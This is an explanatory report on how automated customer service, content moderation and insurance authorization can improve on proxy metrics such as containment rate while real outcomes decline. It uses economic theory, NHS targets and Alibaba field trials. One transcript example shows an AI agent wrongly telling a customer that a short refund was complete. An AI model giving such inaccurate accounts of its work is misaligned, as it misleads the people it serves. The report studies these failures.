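# When automated services look successful on their metrics while the service gets worse

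## What automated services count, and what those counts leave out

Companies, online platforms and insurers increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) for work that their staff used to do, such as answering customers, taking down posts that break a platform's rules, and deciding whether to pay for a medical treatment. The organisation that uses such a system is its deployer, which is often not the firm that built it. Deployers tend to judge the change by figures that their software already collects, such as the cost per contact or the share of conversations that never reached a member of staff. These figures are proxy metrics, which are easy to collect and stand in for the result the organisation wants. An outcome measure records what happened to the person served, such as whether the refund arrived or whether the insurer's refusal was right. Proxies are useful because they often rise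 and fall with outcomes, but when they don't, a service can look more successful as it gets worse.

For example, a customer who returned a pair of shoes three weeks ago opens the shop's chat window and asks where the refund is. The chatbot answers with the shop's refund policy, which promises the money within ten days. The customer already knows that and sees no obvious way to reach a person, so they close the window, and a day later the software logs the conversation as resolved.

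The shoe example is made up, but its last step follows a published rule. The software company Intercom charges $0.99 per resolution for its AI agent, Fin, and its pricing page treats 24 hours of silence after the agent's last answer as an "assumed resolution". If a frustrated customer simply leaves, the deployer still pays. There is no charge if Fin detects frustration and hands the customer over to staff, and the resolution is cancelled if the customer later returns to the same conversation. These safeguards depend on the customer expressing frustration or returning to that conversation, so someone who phones the shop instead presumably still counts as resolved. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, when one setting is switched on, a customer who asks for a person and then goes quiet when the agent requests more details also counts as resolved.

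### Customer service

The deflection rate is the share of contacts that never reach a human agent. The containment rate is the share of automated conversations that end without a transfer to a person. The denominators differ, so a call that goes straight to staff lowers the deflection rate but does not affect the containment rate. Both rates count contacts that no human agent handled. *Actionable Conversational Quality Indicators for Improving Task-Oriented Dialog Systems* (2021) lists containment among the most common industry measures and attributes its appeal to the fact that it converts directly into money. The paper cites a business case that valued a containment rate of 25% at more than $13 million over three years. Academic researchers seldom use the measure because most laboratory chatbots have no staff to transfer conversations to.

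Some customers counted as contained have given up. Lazzaro (2026), in *Why customer service leaders are sounding the alarm on containment rate*, cites a finding by the chatbot company Simplr that up to 20% of contained tickets came from people who left because the bot was no help. This is an upper limit from one firm's own data, published on the site of another vendor that sells a rival metric, so it shows that the problem exists but is weak evidence of its usual size. Containment rates can also count a transfer as a failure when the deployer intended it. Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agent effectiveness*, a guide to its Copilot Studio software, gives the example of a rule that sends any payment above $25,000 to a person. *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense* (2023), a paper on questions that fall outside a chatbot's scope, accordingly counts only handovers "for quality reasons" against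 containment.

Support software opens a ticket for each request. Closing the ticket records a change of status, and a timer can do this as easily as a person can. Atlassian's *Implement Automated Issue Inactivity Follow-ups and Closure in Jira Service Management Cloud* explains how to build such a timer, with the first reminder after three idle business days. A request can also count as resolved when staff are slow to reply. Under one of the rules in Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents*, a ticket counts as an automated resolution if the customer clicks on a suggested help article and then neither the customer nor staff reply publicly within 72 hours. A user on Zendesk's support forum complained that in a busy season, when staff were slow to answer, the software tagged waiting requests as resolved.

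Handling time runs from the start of a conversation to its end, so it doesn't distinguish a quick solution from a quick brush-off. A satisfaction score is the average of the ratings that customers choose to give, usually out of five. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 680,676 chats on Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping platform, and only 17% of them had a rating. The timing of the survey can bias the sample further. Microsoft's *Measuring copilot outcomes* describes a set-up in which the survey appears once the customer has confirmed success, so customers who left dissatisfied may never see it.

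The resolution rate is the one metric in this group that measures an outcome. It is the share of contacts in which the customer's problem was solved, provided the deployer can find out. Many deployers count silence as resolution. Copilot Studio, for example, has a "resolved implied" category for sessions that time out with nothing pending. Zendesk has a language model read the transcripts of many conversations before counting them. This should catch irrelevant answers, but a transcript can't show whether a refund reached a bank account. Clare's *Your Deflection Rate Is Lying to You*, an article for the contact-centre vendor UJET, proposes a much stricter test, under which a contact doesn't count as resolved if the customer cancels, complains, or makes contact again about the same issue, typically within seven days.

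Repeat contact of this kind is harder to fake than silence. In the Taobao data, 43% of chats led to another contact about the same issue within seven days, although the AI was eligible to handle fewer than one chat in ten. Staff were leaving many problems unresolved before AI replaced any of them, so the fair comparison is with their results, not with perfection. Repeat contact also misses customers who give up for good. Expert review of a sample can fill that gap, and it sometimes shows that a highly automated service makes fewer errors. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), domain experts found at least one error in 25.9% of the control group's interactions and in 9.3% of those handled by a newly trained support agent. In roughly five weeks of monitoring after launch, that agent handled well over 80% of its workload automatically and held a satisfaction score of about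 4.1.

### Content moderation

Platforms report how many posts they removed, how many of those they found themselves, and how much rule-breaking material people still saw. The removal count is the simplest of these and the least informative, because wrongful removals raise it as much as rightful ones. Facebook's removals for terrorism rose from 13.5 million to 16.7 million in the third quarter of 2022. Meta's *Integrity and Transparency Reports, Third Quarter 2022* (2022) attributed the increase to harmless videos that had got into the databases its software uses to recognise known terrorist material.

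The proactive rate is the share of removed content that the platform found before any user reported it. *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (Rosen, 2021) reports that the rate for hate speech on Facebook rose from 23.6% to over 97% in a few years. Rosen, then the company's vice president of integrity, warned that this rate does not measure what the platform misses. It is calculated only from removed posts, so a platform that ignored every user report would score 100%. The rate can also fall for good reasons. For bullying on Facebook, it fell from 76.7% to 67.8% in one quarter of 2022, which Meta attributed to more accurate technology and, in part, to a bug.

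Prevalence is the estimated share of content views that go to rule-breaking content. According to Facebook's *An Update on How We Are Doing At Enforcing Our Community Standards* (2019), staff sample views rather than posts and check what percentage showed rule-breaking content, so widely seen posts count for more. User complaints can't replace this sampling, because *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) found only a weak correlation between prevalence and confirmed reports. The estimate also depends on who labels the sample. Measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose in late 2025, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributed the apparent rise to changes in reviewers' training and workflow.

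Prevalence measures outcomes for people who read posts but not for people who write them, and a platform could bring it to zero by deleting everything. Writers need to know the share of removals that were correct, which Meta calls enforcement precision. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. Meta has also described its mistakes as less than 0.1%, but that is a share of everything users posted, removed or not. For a post that has been removed, the chance that the removal was a mistake is closer to one in eleven.

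### Insurance claims

Prior authorization is an insurer's advance decision on whether it will pay for a treatment. In the United States, a doctor's office typically sends the request, and the insurer approves it, refuses it or asks for more information. Insurers use prior authorization to cut low-value or unnecessary care, and KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) calls it one of the country's main tools for restraining costs. A patient or doctor who disagrees with a decision can appeal, asking the insurer to reconsider. In Medicare Advantage, the private plans within the federal programme mainly for people over 65, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer if the insurer upholds its refusal. Medicaid managed care and the Affordable Care Act marketplaces have no automatic referral.

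The denial rate, the share of requests that the insurer refuses, depends heavily on what the insurer makes people ask for. As KFF points out, a company that demands authorization for many services it nearly always approves will show a low rate, while one that exempts its most reliable doctors from asking may show a high one. Decision time runs from request to answer. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency that oversees these programmes, requires most of the insurers concerned to answer urgent requests within 72 hours and others within seven days (CMS, 2024). A wrong refusal meets that standard if it is sent on time. Spending averted is the money the insurer would have paid for the care it refused. Refusing a necessary scan adds as much to this total as refusing a useless one of the same price.

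The overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that are reversed, is the only metric that helps show whether refusals were right. It covers only the few refusals that someone appeals, and a decision may be reversed because it was wrong or because a form arrived late. Insurers must publish the rate as a percentage but don't have to publish the number of appeals, so a reported 0% could mean that every appeal failed or that nobody appealed. CMS (2026) has proposed that insurers publish the counts as well.

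### Who does the work, and what "worse" means

What all these figures mean depends on whether the AI does work that staff used to do (substitution) or helps staff who still do it (assistance). A system that deletes posts by itself is a substitute, while one that queues suspicious posts for a reviewer is an assistant. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, tested assistance at Alibaba, where the software drafted a diagnosis and a proposed solution that the human agent could use, change or ignore. Every customer in that experiment was already talking to a person, so a good containment rate could not hide anyone stuck with a bot. Wang and colleagues tested something close to substitution, in which the AI ran suitable chats itself and a worker watched and stepped in when needed.

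The two experiments also show why a service that customers like less is not necessarily worse. Ratings rose with the assistant and fell substantially on the chats that the autonomous system took over, but repeat contact changed little in either case. This suggests that customers probably got their problems solved about as often as before, and that the ratings changed because the conversations felt different. A less pleasant conversation matters to customers and may affect the firm's sales, but it is a different loss from never receiving a refund.

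### A worked example

In this invented example, a shop receives 1,000 contacts. Its staff cost $8 per contact and solve 90% of the problems they see. The shop then adds a bot that handles every contact first, at $1 each. Of the contacts, 400 pass to staff and 600 end with the bot. Among those 600, the bot solves 330 problems, 150 people give up, and 120 come back later and go straight to staff, with no second bot fee. The middle column below shows what the shop sees if it counts all 600 as solved and doesn't connect the 120 returns with their first contact.

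| | Staff only | With the bot, as reported | With the bot, in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts handled by staff | 1,000 | 400 | 520 |
| Total cost | $8,000 | $4,200 | $5,160 |
| Saving | – | $3,800 | $2,840 |
| Problems solved | 900 | 960 | 798 |
| Cost per solved problem | $8.89 | $4.38 | $6.47 |

A manager who sees 60% containment concludes that the bot can do most of the work. The reported saving of $3,800 supports that conclusion and would lead the manager to staff for 400 contacts, when 520 will arrive. Correcting the saving to $2,840 removes that mistake, but the bot still looks like a clear success, as it does on the true cost per solved problem, which has fallen by more than a quarter. Both figures are correct, but 102 fewer customers get their problem solved, and the number left without a solution has risen from 100 to 202. The shop saves about $28 for each solution lost. Whether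 that trade is a good one depends on what an unsolved problem costs the customer and the shop, which the table doesn't show.

Keeping the bot could still be better than removing it. If the shop handed the 150 people who now give up to staff, and staff solved the usual 90% of their problems, the shop would solve 933 problems in total, more than staff solved alone. The total cost would be $6,360, which is $1,640 less than before the bot. But containment would drop from 60% to 45% and the cost per solved problem would rise from $6.47 to $6.82, so a manager judging by either figure would reject the change.

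## Why a metric and the result it stands for come apart

The manager in the shop example would turn down a change that solved more problems because it lowered the containment rate. Economists and social scientists described such mistakes long before chatbots existed and found several causes. Some causes only exaggerate a real gain, while others can raise a metric as the service gets worse.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

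The best-known statement of the problem comes from central banking. In the early 1970s central banks began to target the money supply, hoping to control inflation. Each country tended to pick the measure of money that had kept the most stable relationship with incomes. Britain adopted a new approach to monetary management in 1971, and Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called the experience "troublesome and at times unhappy". By 1975 many of the old relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed most extreme in the measures that central banks had chosen as targets.

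Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, told a conference in Sydney that year that a statistical pattern is likely to break down once someone uses it "for control purposes". In a later account, reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he describes this as a throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The usual explanation is that people change their behaviour once someone uses a figure to control them. Goodhart adds that the authorities who set a target also want to show that they met it, so they may ignore manipulation of the result by others. A company that has announced large savings from a chatbot has much the same incentive.

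Many people know Goodhart's law in Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Her wording is stronger than Goodhart's remark, which described a tendency. Some targets do remain useful.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell came to a similar view by studying how governments evaluate social programmes. In *Assessing the impact of planned social change*, Campbell (1979) argued that the more a society relies on a figure for its decisions, the more people will try to corrupt the figure, and the more it will distort the work it was meant to monitor. In his examples, the service got worse without anyone having to falsify a record. When an employment office rated staff by the number of cases they handled, staff gave quick, ineffective interviews. When an office counted people placed in jobs, staff concentrated on the easiest cases and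 neglected those who most needed help. Campbell admitted that this evidence was mostly anecdotal.

### What noise does without any cheating

A proxy metric can overstate a gain even if everyone is honest. Let V be the true quality of one version of a service relative to the average version, and let M = V + e be its measured quality, where e is the measurement error. Assume that V and e are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves) with a mean of zero.

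The best estimate of V from M is some multiple kM. To find k, choose the value at which the leftover part, V − kM, has no covariance with M:

cov(V − kM, M) = var(V) − k × [var(V) + var(e)] = 0

For normal variables like these, zero covariance means independence, so the leftover part averages zero whatever M turns out to be. Solving for k gives the expected true value:

E[V | M] = M × var(V) / [var(V) + var(e)]

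Suppose a deployer tests twenty versions of a chatbot and the best one scores ten points above the average. If the error in the scores has the same variance as true quality, the expected real advantage is five points. If the error has three times the variance of true quality, the expected advantage is 2.5 points.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this effect regressional and note that it affects every inexact metric. It is also the mildest variant. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as the easiest to beat because Bayes' rule corrects for it, here by multiplying by k. Since k is always positive, the version with the highest score is still the best choice. Independent noise can therefore explain why a rollout disappoints, but it is no reason to expect the chosen version to be worse than average.

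Independence is the doubtful assumption. If a bad chatbot makes customers give up, and the deployer counts them as successes, true quality falls while the error rises. With a covariance between V and e, the formula becomes:

E[V | M] = M × [var(V) + cov(V, e)] / [var(V) + var(e) + 2cov(V, e)]

The denominator, the variance of M, is always positive. The numerator is negative when the covariance is below −var(V), which requires the error to be negatively correlated with true quality and to vary more than quality does. For example, with var(V) = 1, var(e) = 4 and a covariance of −1.5, the multiplier is −0.25, so a measured gain of ten points predicts a real loss of 2.5 points.

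*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of pushing hard on a metric depends on how common very large errors in the metric are. In the weak form of the law, further pushing is useless for the true goal, while in the strong form it does harm. The strong form is more likely when the errors have a long tail.

Manheim and Garrabrant's other three variants involve more than noise. In the extremal variant, a deployer pushes the metric into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. A chatbot that keeps 30% of conversations from reaching staff may be answering simple questions well, but at 90% it would also have to handle disputes and bereavements. In the causal variant, the deployer moves the metric without moving the goal, for example by taking the phone number off its website to raise the deflection rate.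 In the adversarial variant, someone with different aims exploits the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant give the (possibly apocryphal) example of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. They add that the variants often occur together.

### Measured and unmeasured work

Even a perfectly accurate metric can do damage if it covers only part of the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss the example of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't capture, and instead drill the basic skills they test.

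The result is easy to derive in a simplified version of the model. An employee puts effort t₁ into closing conversations, which the employer counts, and effort t₂ into making sure that problems are solved, which nobody counts. The employer pays a for each unit of t₁. The employee gets b from each unit of t₂, perhaps out of professional pride. The cost of effort is ½t₁² + ½t₂² + c·t₁t₂, where c lies between 0 and 1, so work on either task makes the other more tiring. The employee works at each task until one more unit costs as much as it brings in:

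a = t₁ + c·t₂

b = t₂ + c·t₁

Solving these for effort on the unmeasured task gives t₂ = (b − c·a) / (1 − c²). The reward a has a minus sign, so a larger reward for closed conversations reduces the effort that goes into solving problems. The table shows the effect when b = 1 and c = 0.5.

| Reward for closing conversations | Effort on closing | Effort on solving |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
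| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 2.0 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

Raising the reward by half doubles the measured effort and halves the unmeasured effort. The unmeasured effort falls because the two kinds of work compete. If they helped each other, c would be negative and a higher reward would increase both.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also work out how large the reward should be. In this example, if the measure is exact, their formula sets the best reward at the employer's benefit from a unit of closing minus c times its benefit from a unit of solving. With c at 0.5, the best reward falls below zero once solving is worth more than twice as much as closing. In another example of theirs, a building contractor's unmeasured work is indispensable, and the best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus.

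Software doesn't work for pay, but the people who configure it have limited time, and the firms that sell it respond to the incentives in their contracts. A vendor paid per resolution earns money for anything the contract defines as a resolution, and the firms in Medicare's WISeR pilot, a trial of AI-supported prior authorization, earn a share of the spending that their reviews avert. Automation can also help with the multitask problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. A deployer that gives password resets to a chatbot and leaves disputes to staff on fixed pay is following that advice, as long as it doesn't judge the staff by the chatbot's figures.

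### Targets in English health care

The English National Health Service (NHS) tested many of these ideas on a large scale. From 2001, the government gave each health care organisation a public star rating based on about 50 kinds of targets, and managers who missed the key targets risked their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call the system "targets and terror" and compare it with Soviet planning.

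Reported performance improved. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by spring 2004. By March 2003, almost nobody in England had been waiting more than a year for planned hospital admission. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings, the shares waiting that long were 10%, 16% and 22%.

Some of the reported improvement was not real. Ambulances had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times to meet the limit. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of entry. This may have delayed help for other seriously ill people, because the waiting ambulances could not answer calls. In the studies Bevan and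 Hood cite, between 7% and 33% of organisations gamed their figures in some way. Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the overall improvement was genuine, because nobody had audited the data systematically.

### Seven routes to a flattering figure

Automated services can produce misleading figures in at least seven ways, often without anyone intending to mislead. The examples from automated services below are invented, but several have real parallels in the English health service.

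If a chat is logged as resolved when the customer stops replying, a shopper who gives up without finding out where their refund is counts as a success. A chatbot that drives more people away can therefore get a better score.

When a chat doesn't solve a customer's problem and the customer phones the next day, the chat team reports a success and the phone team reports a new contact.

The management consultant John Seddon called such contacts failure demand, which is demand caused by "a failure to do something or do something right for the ...". The Strategy Unit, an analysis team in the NHS, traces the idea to Seddon's work with telesales in the computer industry, where firms were struggling with repeat calls that their own failures had caused. Open University's *Is some demand unnecessary?* says that up to 80% of calls to service centres come from unhappy customers reporting a problem, though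 this is a maximum, not a typical share. The Strategy Unit post describes how its author sent a company an email and three identical messages in its app before speaking to a person, and still had no solution. If software had answered the first four contacts and the company had counted each separately, its deflection rate for this unsolved problem would have been 80%.

Failure demand can also make an improvement look like a setback. Suppose 600 of a shop's 1,000 contacts are about late refunds, and its chatbot contains 500 of those and 100 of the other 400. Its containment rate is 60%. If the shop starts paying refunds on time, the 600 contacts disappear and the rate drops to 25%.

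**Selective feedback.** A deployer often learns of errors only when someone contests or reports them. Suppose an insurer's software refuses to cover 1,000 scans, 200 of them wrongly, and ten patients appeal and eight win. The insurer knows of eight wrongful refusals when there were 200. Wrongful approvals show up as spending, so anyone who tunes the software on visible costs will tend to make it stricter. Appeals data can at best put bounds on the number of wrongful refusals.

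**An average can hide harm to a smaller group.** Suppose a chatbot raises the overall resolution rate from 80% to 84%. The rate rises to 86% for nine in ten customers but falls to 66% for the rest, who write in a second language. Bevan and Hood report strong allegations that some ambulance organisations did something similar by moving depots from rural areas to towns, which would have helped them reach the 75% target while people in the countryside waited longer.

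Success rates can mislead when the mix of cases changes. Suppose a shop receives equal numbers of easy and hard problems, and its staff solve 95% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones. A chatbot then takes all the easy problems and solves 90% of them. The shop's dashboard now shows 90% for the chatbot and 70% for the staff, although the staff were better at the easy problems and the overall rate has fallen from 82.5% to 80%. People can also change the mix deliberately. Bevan and Hood cite anecdotal evidence that surgeons became reluctant to operate on high-risk patients after death rates were published, even though those patients had the most to gain.

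**Work can shift to people the metric doesn't cover.** Suppose an insurer's new system saves its staff ten minutes per request but makes the doctor's office spend 25 more minutes uploading records. The insurer's cost per decision falls, but each decision takes 15 more minutes of work in total. Work also shifts to customers who must rephrase a question four times, and to users who must write an appeal to get a lawful post restored.

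Automating a service can remove the staff who would have noticed it getting worse. A phone agent who hears three complaints about the same badly sized shoe before lunch might warn the warehouse. A chatbot that isn't built to do this could issue 300 return labels, and the deployer would record 300 resolutions. Bevan and Hood cite research on nursing homes in the United States and Australia, where inspectors got a useful tip-off from a member of staff on nearly every visit. They suggest that a visit to the children's heart surgery unit in Bristol, where death rates were very high and staff were distressed, might have revealed what statistics alone could not. A deployer can partly replace this source by searching transcripts for repeated complaints, and software may find patterns that no single agent would see. But the deployer has to choose to search, and it has little reason to when its dashboard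 shows case after case resolved.

### The case for proxies

Deployers still have good reason to use proxies. A containment rate is available the same day at almost no cost, whereas finding out whether a refund arrived or a refusal was medically right can take weeks and expert labour. A fast, imperfect figure is often better for spotting a broken update. If a chatbot's containment rate halves overnight, something has probably gone wrong, and the deployer can start investigating without a survey. Bevan and Hood borrow a distinction between "dials", indicators that can be read directly, and "tin openers", which prompt an inquiry without answering it. Managers in this field read most figures as dials, although those figures can only prompt an inquiry.

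The English targets also seem to have done some good. In patient surveys, which hospitals could not edit, the share of patients who said they had spent less than four hours in accident and emergency rose from 69% in 2002/03 to 77% in 2004/05. The official figure for 2004/05 was 96%, so hospitals apparently overstated their performance while still improving. The health policy writer Nicholas Timmins, quoted in a London School of Economics summary of Bevan's research, had no doubt that the targets worked and that waiting times fell "sharply and steadily".

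Those hospitals and ambulance services were staffed by people, as were Campbell's employment offices. A call-centre agent can hang up on a difficult customer to keep their average handling time down. Replacing that agent with software removes one opportunity for gaming and leaves a full transcript to check. The old service's figures are therefore a poor standard of accuracy, and misleading figures from an automated service don't by themselves show that automation made them more misleading.

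### What would show a real divergence

According to Bevan and Hood, an organisation that reports meeting its targets may be doing well at everything, neglecting whatever nobody measures, meeting the targets in a way that defeats their purpose, or missing them and manipulating the data. The reported figure looks the same in all four cases, so telling them apart takes other evidence.

Manipulated data can leave traces in the raw records. The number of ambulance calls should fall gradually as response time increases, but in the services that had "corrected" their times, an unnaturally large number fell just inside the eight-minute limit. Neglect of work that has no target may show up in records kept for another purpose. One major hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Its clinical incident forms showed that 25 patients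 had lost their vision over two years as a result. For an automated service, complaints and phone records can reveal neglect in the same way, provided the deployer can match them to the original conversations.

A convincing case that a service got worse while its proxy improved needs both the proxy and the outcome, measured before and after the change for the same kinds of customers. The outcome must have deteriorated by more than chance would explain. A gap between the two figures is not enough, since the hospitals' figure and the patients' answers differed by 19 points even though there was a real improvement. A deployer can get closest to this evidence with a holdout group, a set of cases that it still handles the old way, chosen at random to keep the case mix equal. The deployer must then follow people across every channel, check a sample of decisions that nobody contested, and report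 results separately for groups that the average might hide.

Comparing the chatbot with a holdout group, whose cases people still handle, may not show the effect of losing experienced staff. Those people still notice when a shoe is badly sized and warn the warehouse, which also helps the chatbot's customers. The comparison could therefore look reassuring until the deployer ends the experiment and lets the staff go.

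## Field experiments in customer service

Alibaba's two experiments on Taobao come close to providing this kind of evidence. In both, the company randomly chose which workers would get an AI system and recorded speed, customer ratings and repeat contact for the same chats. One system talked to customers directly, and the other advised the workers who talked to them.

### An AI agent that took over chats

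Wang and colleagues analysed the autonomous system's trial, which covered 647 remote gig workers in August 2024. For the first two weeks, nobody had the AI. For the next 17 days, 302 workers had it and 345 carried on as before. Employee ID numbers determined which group each worker was in.

Alibaba's software labelled a chat "AI-eligible" if it raised a standard problem, and about half of these chats concerned payments. When such a chat reached a worker in the treatment group, a large language model looked up the order, asked the customer questions and proposed a solution, using the same decision trees as human workers. The worker watched and could take over at any time. Two monitoring programs also called the worker in, one when the customer seemed frustrated and the other when the request went beyond what the AI could handle. Workers in both groups handled all other chats themselves.

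A plain before-and-after comparison would mix up the effect of the AI with anything else that changed in mid-August, such as a sales promotion. Wang and colleagues therefore used difference-in-differences analysis, which takes the change among workers who got the AI and subtracts the change among those who didn't. In simplified form, the regression is:

Y(i,t) = β × Treat(i,t) + θ(i) + μ(t) + controls + error

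Here Y is the average result for worker i on day t, and Treat is 1 for a worker who had the AI that day and 0 otherwise. The term θ accounts for lasting differences between workers, and μ accounts for whatever affected everyone on a given day. The controls cover the previous day's workload and mix of customers. The effect of the AI is β, which the table gives for each kind of chat.

| | AI-eligible chats | Other chats | All chats |
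|---|---|---|---|
| Share of chats | 5.8% | 94.2% | 100% |
| Duration | −16.8% | −1.8% | −3.2% |
| Repeat contact within seven days | +2.3 points* | +0.2 points* | +0.3 points* |
| Customer rating (out of five) | −0.412 | +0.091 | +0.055* |

*Not statistically significant.

The paper's duration figures are slightly off because they are coefficients for the logarithm of duration, read directly as percentages. A coefficient of −0.168 means a fall of about 15.5%. That is still a large gain in speed, and a manager who watched only handling time would have called the AI a success, even though the customers it served gave it much lower ratings.

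Repeat contact is the better guide to whether customers got their problems solved. Its change for AI-eligible chats was not significant, but the standard error is 1.5 points, so the data are consistent with anything from a fall of 0.6 points to a rise of 5.2. When Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis by the hour instead of by the day, they found a significant rise of 2.5 points. A small increase in unsolved problems therefore seems more likely than none.

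The AI also handled only about 11,500 (1.7%) of the 680,676 chats usually cited for the trial. The rest were in the control group, took place before the start date, or were not eligible for the AI to take.

### How the overall rating hid the loss

Anyone who looked only at the average rating would have missed the problem. Weighting the two effects by their share of chats gives:

0.058 × (−0.412) + 0.942 × 0.091 = −0.024 + 0.086 = +0.062

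This is close to the paper's direct estimate of +0.055. The two differ slightly because the regression gives equal weight to each worker's day, however many chats it contained. Because the AI had so few customers, a much smaller gain among everyone else outweighs their loss of nearly half a point.

If both effects stayed the same as the AI took on more work, the loss on AI-eligible chats would cancel the gain on the others once AI-eligible chats made up 18% of the total (0.412 × s = 0.091 × (1 − s), where s is their share). At 40%, the average rating would fall by 0.11 points. The effects would probably change as the AI moved on to harder problems, but the calculation shows that a flat average during a small pilot gives a deployer little reassurance about a larger deployment.

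Ratings rose even in chats that the AI never touched, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the AI freeing some of the workers' attention for harder cases. Taobao's workers handle about three chats at once. Those with the AI switched away from their own chats slightly less often and spent about six seconds less away from each one, compared with an average of 213 seconds across the dataset. Six seconds is a small change to explain a ratings gain of 0.091 points, though, and the gain shrinks to 0.058 in the hourly analysis.

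The gain also depended on Alibaba keeping all its workers. In the trial, the AI handled a few easy chats, which left workers with more attention for the rest. A company that cut its staff in proportion to the AI's workload would presumably lose this benefit and still get the lower ratings.

All the rating results come from the 17% of chats that customers chose to rate. Response rates were similar for workers with and without the AI, but AI-eligible chats are such a small part of the total that a change among them would barely affect the overall rate. The measured fall of 0.412 overstates the true fall if annoyed customers were more likely to rate the AI, and understates it if they left without giving a rating.

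### What happened when a worker stepped in

Wang and colleagues also found that a worker took over most of the AI's chats, either because a monitoring program raised an alarm or because the worker decided to. The AI's containment rate, the share of chats it handled without a worker taking over, was only 35%.

| How the chat went | Share | Duration | Repeat contact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
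| Technical escalation (request beyond the AI) | 44.1% | +19.1% | +0.4 points* | −0.007* |
| Emotional escalation (customer frustrated or doubtful) | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6.0 points | −0.928 |
| Worker stepped in before any alarm | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points* | −0.524 |
| No escalation | 35.0% | −64.6% | −0.6 points* | −0.858 |

*Not significant at the 5% level.

These durations are also log coefficients, which differ noticeably from percentage changes at this size. After conversion to percentages, chats with an emotional escalation took about 50% longer than similar chats that people handled throughout, and chats with no escalation were about 48% shorter.

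When a request was simply too hard for the AI, handing it to a worker took longer, but customers were as satisfied as usual and no more likely to come back. One transcript in the paper gives an example. A customer had paid 653 and received a refund of only 598. The AI replied that the refund had gone through and that there was no issue. A worker then took over, found a service fee that the refund had left out, and returned the rest.

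The contained chats are harder to judge because they took half the time and led to no more repeat contact, yet customers rated them almost a point lower. Wang and colleagues think that the AI solved customers' problems about as well as a person would have, but that customers disliked how it communicated.

The figures in this second table come from matched pairs of chats, not directly from the random assignment. Chats in the control group had no AI and so no escalations, which left no natural group to compare each type with. Wang and colleagues therefore paired every AI chat with a similar chat that a control worker had handled. They matched on twelve characteristics, including the type of problem, the customer's history and the worker's record before the trial. They also had a language model score the customer's first message for emotion and urgency. The matching produced 11,069 pairs.

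Matching on the start of a chat can't remove differences that appear later. The emotional group contains, by definition, customers who became frustrated. Their matches began in a similar mood, but many of those chats will have gone smoothly. Some of the frustrated customers would have been unhappy with a human too, perhaps because their request was refused. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates the harm in emotional escalations. For chats with no escalation, it should understate the harm, since these chats went well enough not to trigger one. That makes their low ratings more striking and their normal level of repeat contact less so.

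The matched results can be checked against the randomised ones by weighting the four types by their share of chats. The weighted average is a fall in ratings of 0.45 points, close to the randomised estimate of 0.41. For repeat contact, it is a rise of only 0.1 points, compared with 2.3 in the randomised results. That gap is within the margin of error, but the matched results can't show whether repeat contact rose.

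### Why late rescue failed

Emotional escalations came late in the conversation, after negative feeling had built up. By a rough calculation from the paper's averages, these customers had gone through about seven rounds of messages with the AI before a person arrived, compared with about three in technical escalations. When workers stepped in on their own initiative they also did so early, and repeat contact may even have fallen. (Workers could choose which chats to enter, however, and may have picked the ones they could save.)

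The paper's second explanation is that workers tried less hard. They sent an average of 8.9 messages after an emotional escalation and 10.0 after a technical one. A language model that graded their messages classified them as proactive in 44% of chats after emotional escalations and 58% after technical ones, but rated them equally empathetic. Wang and colleagues call this learned helplessness, meaning that people stop trying when they expect to fail. In the Tuck School of Business article *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, co-author Lauren Lu suggests giving workers who take on these chats extra training, incentives and recognition.

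The difference in effort is fairly small, and one fewer message could also mean that an angry customer had stopped cooperating. Pay may also have influenced the result. Workers could earn a quality bonus on ordinary chats, but according to the paper, their pay for AI-eligible chats depended only on the number of chats. Holmstrom and Milgrom warned about this kind of incentive. But the same pay rule applied to technical escalations, where the rescue succeeded, so it can't explain the contrast between the two kinds of escalation. The long wait for a human looks like the stronger explanation. It is also easier for a deployer to address, by making the frustration alarm more sensitive, though that would lower the containment rate.

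### An AI assistant for human agents

The other experiment, by Ni and colleagues, ran earlier, from 23 January to 19 February 2024. It involved 5,940 agents with less than a year in the job. Alibaba gave 2,895 of them an assistant that suggested a diagnosis and a solution near the start of each chat.

With access to the assistant, agents identified the customer's issue 8.2% faster and finished chats 1.1% sooner, a saving of less than six seconds. Ratings rose by 0.042 points. The estimated change in repeat contact, which this study counted over three days, was zero with a standard error of 0.2 points, so a change of more than about half a point is unlikely. This is much firmer evidence of no change than the trial of the autonomous agent offered.

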